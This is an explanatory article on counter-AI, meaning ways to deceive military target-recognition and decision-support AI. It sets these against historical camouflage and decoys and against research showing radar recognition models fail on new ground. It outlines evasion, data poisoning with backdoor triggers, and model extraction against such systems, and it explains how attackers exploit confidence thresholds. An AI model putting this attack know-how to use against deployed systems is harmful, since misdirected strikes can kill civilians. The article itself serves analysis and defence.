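# Counter-AI: how military AI systems can be deceived, and what that means for relying on them

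## What is counter-AI?

Counter-AI is action meant to make an adversary's artificial intelligence (AI) system fail, mislead its users or lose their trust. Armed forces use AI to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer weapons onto them, and turn intelligence into lists of proposed targets. These systems all draw conclusions from data that an enemy can often manipulate. Methods include paint, inflatable tanks, false radio signals and doctored training images.

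Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city under frequent Russian drone attack, has some defences that are counter-AI and others that aren't. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting there, and plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. The sheeting is counter-AI because it does nothing to the drone itself and works only if the software on board fails to recognise a propane tank, whereas the netting stops a drone no matter what guides it.

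Jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot isn't counter-AI, but it is a major reason counter-AI matters. Electronic warfare has been one of the main drivers of autonomy, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, because onboard software can continue an attack after jamming cuts the control link. Some of the drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna for an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Such a drone has no control link to jam, so defenders have to shoot it down, block its path or deceive it.

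Writers disagree about what to call counter-AI and what it includes. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, use "counter-AI warfare" for the Chinese military's training in altering how vehicles look to sensors, feeding bad data to an opponent and spotting errors in its own machines. A former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief mostly means protecting one's own AI, while an essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, means breaking the enemy's. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2025) prefers "AI counter measures" and includes radio-frequency weapons that attack the computer hardware. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council study produced with the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, takes the broadest view and counts damage to undersea cables, power supplies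 and data centres among the ways to attack military AI.

The narrower sense is preferable because a severed cable is the same problem, with the same repair, whether or not the data centre it serves runs AI. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers those that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems and leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity.

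### From sensor to strike

Developers train a model to recognise tanks from examples, without writing a description of a tank into it. They collect labelled images (the training data), and an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training (the test data). A good test score predicts good performance only on images that resemble the test images.

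Developers of self-targeting drones typically use thousands of training images to teach broad classes such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use far more, with 500,000 hours of war video, or about 57 years of continuous footage. An enemy who can slip false examples into such a collection, or change the labels, influences the weapon before it leaves the factory.

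When the system is in use, the chain begins with a sensor. A camera records visible light. A thermal imager records heat, so it works in the dark. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received along a flight path into an image, by day or night and through cloud. An acoustic sensor picks up the sound of an engine or a rotor. A radio receiver picks up transmissions, which can reveal a headquarters or a drone pilot. At this stage the enemy can change the object, for instance by covering or cooling it, or change the signal on its way to the sensor, with smoke or a false transmission.

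The sensor's output goes to a detector, which marks the parts of an image that may contain something of interest, usually by drawing boxes. A classifier then gives each box a label and a score. Many current models do both jobs in one pass. Distant vehicles are harder to recognise because they fill only a few pixels. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported in April 2026 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had found that the range of automatic target recognition in Ukraine had increased from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. At this step, an enemy can either change the object's appearance so that the score comes out wrong or tamper with the model itself.

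The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and the system reports an object only if its score reaches a fixed value called the confidence threshold. Developers have to measure how often detections with a given score are correct, because a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the object is a tank.

Where to put the threshold is an uncomfortable choice. Take an invented case in which a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 50 are tanks:

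| Threshold | Tanks reported | Tanks missed (false negatives) | Other objects reported as tanks (false positives) | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 46 | 4 | 90 | 34% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 lets the system detect 11 more tanks and adds 80 false alarms. The model and images are the same in both rows, but the system now also reports every object that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, whether or not it is a tank. False alarms increase quickly because most objects in a landscape aren't tanks.

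The same arithmetic makes published error rates hard to interpret. Ukraine's Zvook network, which identifies drones by their sound at up to 4.8 kilometres, has a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent, according to CSIS figures reported by The Decoder. If 1.6 per cent of its alarms are false, that is excellent. But if the rate means 1.6 per cent of all the sounds a station analyses, a station analysing 10,000 harmless sounds a day would raise 160 false alarms.

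A deceiver can exploit either a high or a low threshold. A high threshold favours camouflage, since a modest drop in a tank's score is enough to keep it out of the report, while decoys need only a rough likeness to pass a low one. An army that lowers its threshold because it keeps missing camouflaged vehicles makes the enemy's decoys more effective.

The tracker then follows the chosen object from one video frame to the next. VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»* describes how lock-on works in Ukrainian drones, though it is a Russian site's repost of a British Forces News report and should be treated with some care. The operator marks the target, and the onboard computer stores its outline, colour and texture. The software then compares each new frame with that pattern and steers the drone to keep the target centred. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman gives a similar account to UNN,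 and adds that the software doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. A tracker can therefore lose a vehicle that goes behind smoke, or switch to a similar object beside it.

In most systems, a person authorises the strike, and an enemy can try to deceive that person too. A drone operator may see the software's conclusion before the evidence. "You might not even see the target," says a speaker in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), who adds that the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box on it. If the box is wrong, the operator has only seconds to notice that from a small, shaky picture. An enemy can also cause so many false alarms that the operator starts to dismiss the true ones.

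The last step is the strike, and the Zaporizhzhia case shows the danger when a drone misses its target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew toward a petrol station where, investigators believe, its software had picked out propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, and three civilians died. Nothing suggests that deception caused the miss, but a drone that loses its target because a defender has hidden it still carries its explosive, and the defender can't control where it comes down.

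### Systems that merge many feeds

A decision-support system is software that assembles and analyses data and recommends options to commanders or analysts. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the US military. According to Vision of Humanity, it grew out of a Pentagon project to identify targets in radar, video and satellite imagery. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post account, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and the language model Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking.

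The chain resembles the drone's, with a merging step in the middle. Recognition models process each feed. Fusion software then groups reports that appear to concern the same object, turning a radar return, a thermal image and an intercepted radio call into one entry on a map. The system ranks the entries and proposes targets, which officers accept or reject.

Fusion makes it harder for an enemy to create a convincing decoy. A wooden tank may look real in a photograph, but it gives off no engine heat and makes no radio calls. But merging data also obscures where each report came from. If two reports trace back to the same decoy and the software treats them as independent, the false target seems more credible because it is counted twice. Commanders see one symbol on a map and may not know how weak the evidence for it is.

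Kunertova describes another kind of attack, in which an enemy floods decision-support systems with inputs that are inaccurate or fit no category. The experts she interviewed and the participants in her workshop judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. This ranking is based on informed opinion rather than measurement, but it is plausible because a commander who receives hundreds of recommendations a day can't check each one against the raw sensor data.

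### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Computer scientists classify attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. The plastic sheeting in Zaporizhzhia is an evasion attack of the simplest kind. Researchers focus on a more sophisticated kind, the adversarial example, which is an input computed to make a model err. According to NIST, the change is often too small for a human to notice. A soldier covering a truck seldom needs a change that subtle unless a person will also check the picture.

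In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model during training, so that the finished model misbehaves. One form leaves a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones that normally require control over both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and then show it to the finished model.

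In an extraction attack, the attacker steals a model or makes a working copy of it, either by sending it many queries and recording the answers or by capturing the device that holds it. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a paper on military and infrastructure networks, explains that repeated queries reveal the model's decision boundary, the line in its data that separates one answer from another, and that an attacker who knows this boundary can work out how to evade the original. Capturing the device can be quicker. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images that the drones navigated by and the code that listed the classes of object to attack.

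How much the attacker knows matters as much as the timing. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target model. A black-box attack assumes no access to the model's internals, though the attacker can usually submit inputs and see the results. Other attacks assume partial knowledge. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they rely only on the interface that every user has. That reasoning fits a commercial internet service better than a weapon. A tank crew can't see how an approaching drone scored their tank, only whether it attacked. The attacker's best option is often to design a deception against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. A captured drone is valuable partly because it can give the attacker something close to white-box knowledge.

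### Hiding real targets and inventing false ones

Nearly every deception in this field aims either to hide a real target, causing a false negative, or to invent a false one, causing a false positive. Singer and Graham describe the goal as making an enemy's AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat".

Hiding a vehicle is harder than using a decoy. The vehicle has to stay hidden from every sensor that passes over, at every angle, for as long as it stays in place, and one clear image may be enough to expose it. A decoy only has to fool the enemy once, for long enough to draw fire. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) opens with an example from an exercise on the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert. One side fired on what looked like the other's artillery and saw plumes rise from the batteries, which were actually decoys set as a trap.

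Some deceptions do a bit of both. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical pattern on military vehicles that makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. The drone still detects the vehicles but no longer lists them as targets. The reverse error, labeling a civilian object as military, can kill bystanders, and an enemy who provokes it by placing decoys near homes is partly responsible for those deaths.

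The two aims also reinforce each other. An army that has wasted missiles on decoys will probably become more sceptical, raise its thresholds or demand a second look before firing, any of which gives the real vehicles a better chance of escaping.

### Where a human still decides

In the US systems that officials have described publicly, AI recommends targets and people approve them. An official video on CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* page, about an Army exercise in March 2026, shows the same division of labour in the artillery, where an AI system called Project Talon analyses data from many sources to identify and recommend targets. But approval may be a weak check when it happens at high speed. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before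 it. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* cites critics who say that human oversight is shrinking to a rubber stamp. The strike count can't settle whether they are right, because it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target or how many proposals they refused. Still, armies are under pressure to keep human review short. Shaza Arif (2025), in The Forge's *Understanding Adversarial AI*, calls a human in the loop one of the main protections against deceived AI, but concedes that it reduces the speed for which armies bought the AI.

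Most AI-assisted drones in Ukraine have worked differently. Meduza writes that until now both sides have used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Even this limited use seems to improve accuracy greatly. CSIS, as cited by The Decoder, puts the hit rate of small piloted drones at 10 to 20 per cent without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Those figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a financial interest in promoting the guidance modules they sell.

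CSIS also concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and engaged targets by itself. Later reports make that conclusion partly out of date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes Ukraine's Hornet drones, which find and track vehicles after launch toward a general area.

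The July strike on Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case so far, and the evidence is good but incomplete. Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators supplied the findings and showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Even in this case, humans chose the petrol station and launched the drone toward it, leaving the final choice of object to the software.

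An expert who spoke to UNN doubts that the human operator will disappear in the short or even the medium term, because an error on a long autonomous flight could make the weapon hit friendly troops or civilians. A counter-AI deception has to fool both the operator and the model if the operator's last decision is to pick the target from a video image, but only the model if that decision is to pick an area on a map.

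## What did camouflage and decoys achieve before AI?

For most of the twentieth century, military deception had to fool people, and what it achieved was hard to measure. Dazzle painting in the First World War was meant to fool submarine commanders looking through periscopes. British decoys in the Second World War were meant to fool bomber crews at night and German intelligence staffs, and Yugoslav decoys in Kosovo were meant to fool pilots flying nearly three miles up.

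### Dazzle painting at sea

In April 1917, two months after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, Norman Wilkinson, a marine artist serving in the British naval reserve, proposed painting merchant ships in large patches of contrasting colour. His aim, quoted in *The Dazzling Zoologist* (Murphy and Bellamy, 2009), was not to hide the ship but to "so distort the form of the vessel" that submarine crews would aim badly. *Ship Camouflage* (Blodgett, 1919), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why hiding was hopeless. In clear weather no grey paint made a ship disappear at less than 5,000 yards, and a submarine's underwater microphones could detect a ship ten or twelve miles away.

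A torpedo could take most of a minute to arrive, so the commander had to aim at where the ship would be. He judged its course from the way its masts, funnels and upper decks lined up. He estimated range by measuring the ship's image against marks in the eyepiece, then used that range to estimate speed, so an error in the range carried over into the speed. Dazzle broke up the lines he used to judge course.

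An example shows how large an error the paint had to cause. Suppose a 100-metre ship steams at 12 knots on a course 60 degrees off the line back to the submarine, and the torpedo runs at 36 knots. If the commander reads the course as 45 degrees but gets everything else right, a torpedo meant for the middle of the ship and fired from 1,000 metres passes 55 metres behind that point, narrowly missing the ship. From 2,000 metres it passes 110 metres behind. With an error of 10 degrees the distances are 35 and 69 metres, so the closer shot still hits. Blodgett wrote that submarine crews already allowed for an error of 10 degrees, and he thought 15 would ruin the attack.

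Sailors who saw the painted ships were often astonished. Raven's *The Development of Naval Camouflage 1914* reprints a report from HMS Mischief, which passed a convoy of eight ships in October 1917. The sixth was dazzle-painted and seemed to be on a different course from the rest, although it was on the same one. The captain asked all his officers what its course was, and none came within four compass points, or 45 degrees.

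This testimony is weaker than it sounds. The officers knew they were judging paint, since the Admiralty had specially asked them to report on it, according to *WHAT "DAZZLE" DID*, a 1919 press report. They also weren't tracking a target to sink it. Raven prints the most famous tribute, "the best camouflage I have ever seen", among reports from British ships, though popular accounts credit it to a U-boat captain.

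The Admiralty put the scheme into service before it had better evidence. It ordered a first ship painted in May 1917 and fifty more before anyone had established whether the paint worked, Murphy and Bellamy write, and eventually some 4,000 merchant ships and 400 naval vessels wore dazzle. Warships Research's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026) describes an Admiralty letter that called its value almost impossible to judge and proposed a committee to study the results. The committee finished its report on 31 July 1918. The Admiralty's figures from that year compare painted and unpainted ships:

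| | Dazzled ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

The dazzled ships were larger, as the last row shows, and size alone could explain the first two rows. A large ship is a more tempting target and can survive more damage, so submarines might attack dazzled ships more often and sink fewer of those they hit, whatever the effect of the paint. Neither figure counts misses, which the paint was supposed to cause. The amidships figure is the most favourable to dazzle, because a longer ship should, if anything, take more hits near its middle, and the dazzled ships took fewer. But larger ships also tended to be faster, and speed makes a ship harder to hit whatever its colour.

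Total losses don't show whether dazzle paint protected ships. Submarines hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918, according to *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024). Dazzle arrived in 1917, when U-boat activity tripled, and historians usually credit the later fall to the convoys that began in the middle of that year. Nobody ran a controlled comparison. A wartime speaker, whose talk the Naval History and Heritage Command has published, noted that in the latest weekly figures submarines had sunk 28 ships and attacked 19 others without success, but he couldn't say whether paint was the reason for the misses.

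The Admiralty concluded that the evidence showed no material benefit or harm from dazzle paint, and suggested continuing it on a smaller scale because crews felt safer in painted ships. The US Navy considered the value of camouflage "beyond doubt", particularly for large, fast ships. German records later supported the sceptics. A reader's comment on Roads to the Great War (2014) quotes Guy Hartcup's book *Camouflage* for a 1931 verdict that it was doubtful whether dazzle alone had made any submarine commander misjudge course and speed. The report is third-hand, but it draws on evidence from the observers the paint was meant to fool.

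Lovell and colleagues finally ran something close to the missing experiment. Sixteen people, most of them from an online sailing group, looked at a computer model of the liner Mauretania in plain grey or one of five patterns and turned an icon to match its course. A pattern of regular circles, drawn as if receding into the distance, shifted the apparent course by about 10 degrees. A simplified version of the ship's wartime dazzle shifted it by about 9, and an earlier blotched scheme by less than 1. In a second, much stronger illusion, which appeared even with grey paint, ships within about 30 degrees of broadside seemed to be sailing parallel to the horizon. Depending on the ship's course, the pattern could add to the protection this illusion gave or cancel part of it. In simulated attacks, dazzle helped only when the ship was fast and the submariner was not very prone to the horizon illusion.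 Researchers at Aston University reanalysed Blodgett's experiment and also found a weaker effect than he had, according to the Western Front Association's *How effective was dazzle camouflage?* (2025).

Dazzle probably confused people only briefly and some of the time, and rarely by enough to save a ship. The horizon illusion weakened as participants gained experience. Wartime designers had tried to prevent such learning by giving each of the first fifty transports a different pattern, according to Historical RFA's *INDUSTRY'S DAZZLING EFFECT IN WW1*. Dazzle exploited the way people read perspective, so we can't infer from its record whether the stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine confuse software.

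### Decoy fires and a phantom army

British decoys in the Second World War worked best when the enemy could see very little. Colonel John Turner, who ran the Air Ministry's decoy programme, built dummy airfields with imitation aircraft for the daytime and laid out rows of lamps in empty fields to resemble runways at night. The lamps drew far more attacks than the dummy airfields. A German crew could photograph a dummy airfield in daylight and compare it with earlier pictures, but at night it could see little except the lights.

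After the bombing of Coventry in November 1940, Turner's teams built decoy fires known as Starfish sites in open country near British cities. German raids routinely began with specialist crews, who found the target with radio beams and set it alight so that the crews behind them could aim at the flames. The British waited for the first bombs, then lit the decoy a few miles away while firefighters tried to put out the real fires. German crews would have recognised a decoy that burned before the raid began or long after the city was ablaze. Britain eventually had more than 200 of these sites.

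Counting the craters around a decoy overstates how many bombs it diverted, because some would have landed there anyway. Night bombers in 1940 and 1941 often missed whole cities even when no decoy misled them.

The deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 was more ambitious because its target was an intelligence staff that compared reports from many sources. The plan, Fortitude South, invented an American army group in south-east England under General George Patton, supposedly preparing to land near Calais. Operators sent the radio traffic that its headquarters would have sent. Dummy landing craft sat in the rivers and harbours of eastern England. German spies whom Britain had turned, above all the Spaniard Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, reported unit badges and troop movements that fitted the story. Allied aircraft bombed the Calais region heavily as well as Normandy. On the night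 of the invasion, bombers flew slow, precise circuits and dropped strips of metal foil, which looked on German radar like convoys approaching the coast farther east. Some of the formations assigned to the invented army were real and would go to Normandy later, so a German analyst who checked part of the story could find it true.

The story also matched what many German commanders already believed, since Calais offered the shortest crossing and the shortest road to Germany. It could continue even after the landings began. Garbo told his handlers on 9 June that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Britain was reading German coded messages, so the planners could see which parts of the story the Germans had accepted, feedback that dazzle's designers didn't have.

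Roger Hesketh, who helped run Fortitude and studied captured German records after the war, credited the double agents with most of its effect and the dummy craft with very little, partly because few German aircraft got through to photograph them. The dummies may still have been worth building, since one good photograph of an empty harbour could have discredited the agents. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* (2007) that historians have exaggerated the effect of the whole scheme, because the Germans had their own reasons to keep guarding Calais. Deceptions that confirm what an enemy already thinks are the easiest to make convincing, but their effect is hard to judge because nobody can say with confidence what the enemy would have done without them.

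The Soviet Union made this kind of coordination a routine part of planning. Its term, *maskirovka*, literally "masking", covers camouflage, decoys, radio silence, feints and false information, from a single gun position up to national strategy. Before the offensive in Belarus in June 1944, Soviet troops there moved at night and kept off the radio. Far to the south, other units staged a false build-up with dummy tanks and guns, which real fighters and anti-aircraft guns defended. German intelligence expected the main attack in Ukraine, where the Red Army had been advancing all spring, and the German command moved a panzer corps there from the sector the Soviets were about to attack. As in Normandy, the deception reinforced what the Germans already believed, so it's hard to tell how much the decoys contributed.

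### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles in woods, barns and villages, and set out tanks made of wood and plastic sheeting and guns made from pipes and old wheels. The claims about what the bombing destroyed then shrank as investigators looked more closely:

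| | US claim, June 1999 | NATO assessment, September 1999 | Air Force ground count, as reported by Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | about 450 | 389 | 20 |

The last column comes from *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), in which Newsweek described a suppressed US Air Force report. Investigators had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter and found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. Yugoslav forces had also left Kosovo in June with hundreds of tanks, carriers and guns, which suggested that the bombing had not shattered the army.

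NATO's higher figures and the low ground count measure different things. A wreck is strong evidence of a kill, but Yugoslav troops had time to tow away damaged vehicles for repair, parts or concealment, so a missing wreck is only weak evidence that a strike failed. NATO's assessors therefore also accepted cockpit video, satellite pictures and interviews with aircrew. This allowed them to include kills that left no wreck, but they could also count one vehicle twice if several pilots attacked it, or count an already burned-out vehicle as a new kill.

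The true number of tanks is probably between 14 and 93, and the surviving evidence doesn't allow a much narrower estimate. The gap between the two figures includes misses, double counting and vehicles that the Yugoslavs removed, as well as the effect of the decoys, so it doesn't measure how well the decoys worked. To isolate their effect, investigators would have needed to know how many decoys there were, where each one stood and which bombs the pilots had aimed at them.

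Cockpit video is also weak proof because it usually comes from the same camera the pilot used to identify the target. If the pilot mistook a plywood tank for a real one, the recording of its destruction will appear to confirm both the identification and the kill. An army that used such recordings to label training images would train its recognition software to identify decoys as tanks.

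## Why do target-recognition models fail in new conditions?

Target-recognition models often fail even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In training, a model learns to use anything in the images that correlates with the right label, even if it isn't part of the object. If most training pictures of enemy trucks show dusty summer roads and most pictures of civilian trucks show city streets, the model can learn to use dust as a clue, which stops working in winter. Engineers call this kind of difference between training data and the data a model is used on a distribution shift. These shifts are constant in combat because units move to new ground, seasons change, and drones fly higher or lower than the ones that collected the training images.

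### Recognising tanks with the tanks removed

The clearest evidence comes from radar, where researchers have shared one set of test images since the 1990s. The US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon research agency DARPA released the set, called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which consists of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The standard test uses ten vehicle types, of which nine are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and one is an American bulldozer. Each image is a small square with a vehicle in the middle and grass around it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

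Scores of about 99 per cent are common because the standard test is easy. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a training set of 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizon, and a test set of 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles from almost every compass direction, so nearly every test image closely resembles a training image.

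The grass around a vehicle also helps models identify it. Researchers warned as early as 2004 that recognition methods were exploiting this background, and a survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), listed high scores with the target absent among the major flaws of the MSTAR dataset. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the experiment with a modern network. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-by-128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A much smaller network scored 40 per cent with a frame only eight pixels wide.

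A network can identify a tank in MSTAR from the grass around it, because the ground differs slightly from one vehicle type to the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, compared the average brightness of each vehicle with that of the surrounding ground. The ratio varied between vehicle types but was nearly the same in the training and test images. When they evened out the ratio, networks relied less on the background, although the largest ones still used its texture. Each vehicle may have stood on a different patch of grass, some taller or damper than others, but the collection details that could confirm this aren't public.

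A network that can use the grass might still ignore it when the vehicle is visible. Shaya's network scored 98.5 per cent with nearly all the grass blacked out, so it didn't need the background. To find out what normally trained networks use, Li and colleagues replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the background with noise in every combination and averaged how much each part contributed to the score for the correct type. The background's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks. It was highest in the network with the best test accuracy, so a researcher who chose among them by MSTAR score would have picked the one that relied most on the grass.

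### New ground, angles and versions

Liu and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a harder collection, ATRNet-STAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, with the radar looking down at angles from 15 to 60 degrees. Shaya ran the same blackout tests on it:

| Training and test images | Whole image | Vehicle blacked out | Surroundings blacked out |
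|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, trained and tested on open ground | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, trained on open ground, tested in a city, a factory and woodland | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

Blacking out the surroundings raises accuracy on new ground by eight points, so the background was causing some of the network's errors. Even then, the network got more than two thirds of its answers wrong. Some background remained, because Shaya kept an 80-pixel square around vehicles that typically measure 45 pixels across. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can also change the vehicle's own echo, by blocking part of it or laying their own echoes over it. A vehicle parked beside a factory wall may therefore be harder to identify even if its driver wasn't trying to hide it.

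These figures come from a test in which the network had to choose among 40 types, some of them similar cars. A soldier may only need to know that something is a truck, so the figures don't show what share of tanks an army would miss.

Viewing angle matters about as much as the ground. Shaya trained networks on equal numbers of images from different angles and found that accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 at 30 and 26 at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Changes to the radar itself reduced accuracy less. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different frequency band, the best network still scored 89 per cent.

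MSTAR's own angle test looks more reassuring, though it uses only four quite different vehicles. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), an ordinary network trained at 17 degrees scored 91 per cent at 30 degrees, even though the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a fifth of its training images.

The same paper tested the network on versions of the T-72 and BMP-2 that weren't in its training set and differed in details such as side skirts. The network averaged 58 per cent accuracy and labelled 159 of 573 images of one T-72 as BMP-2s. Part of the drop is explained by the training labels, 30 per cent of which were wrong. But wrong labels probably don't explain most of it, because on the standard ten-vehicle test the network scored 86 per cent with 20 per cent of its labels wrong and 78 per cent with 40 per cent wrong. The new versions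 may have lowered its accuracy by 20 points or more.

### What war adds

A turned turret, extra equipment, different materials, camouflage or a partly blocked view can all change a vehicle's radar echo, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). Crews at war change most of these. They weld on anti-drone cages, hang nets and keep driving damaged vehicles. Nets and smoke also hide the outlines that a camera-based model depends on. A burned-out tank may still look enough like a working one to be targeted again.

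Driverless-car companies can fill gaps like these by collecting more pictures. Armies often can't, because pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). Radar images are particularly scarce, which *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the cost of collecting them and the secrecy around military data. The ATRNet-STAR dataset took nearly two years to build, even though its makers could hire the vehicles and park them where they liked. Developers can generate artificial images of enemy equipment, but simulated radar images still differ from measured ones.

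Some changes in how targets look are too new to be in any training data. For example, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) describes zebra stripes on Russian trucks.

Opposing armies can also use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s and BMP-2s, and each has captured vehicles from the other. Even a model that identifies every vehicle type correctly can't tell which side a vehicle is on. Crews paint recognition marks on their vehicles, but paint doesn't show up in a radar image, so whether a tank is hostile has to be judged from its position, movements or radio traffic.

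### Accuracy figures from the US military

The best-known failure is that of an experimental US Air Force program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down, and it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The program's confidence in its answers was 90 per cent, a figure often misreported as its earlier accuracy. Military Times writes that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from this case which change caused the failure.

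Published accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after the first combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Lawfare, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, reports that special operators in the early deployment in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later saw some value in it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

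Both figures could be correct. Accuracy may mean the share of real objects that the software labels correctly, while Lawfare's figure refers to the share of the software's reports that are false. In the invented drone survey described earlier, the software found 46 of 50 tanks at the lower threshold, but only about a third of its reports were correct.

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in snow. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, which would help to explain the drop, though snow makes tanks harder for people to recognise too. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank in much easier conditions,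 at a base in North Carolina on a summer evening in 2020. These figures are at least two years older than the software that US forces used against Iran, so they don't show how accurate that software was.

The high hit rates that CSIS gives for guided drones in Ukraine are consistent with the poor results, because those drones mostly track a target that an operator has already chosen. The software doesn't have to recognise a type of vehicle from images collected in another country or season, so distribution shift should affect it much less. The problem gets worse when an army uses the software to search for targets on its own.

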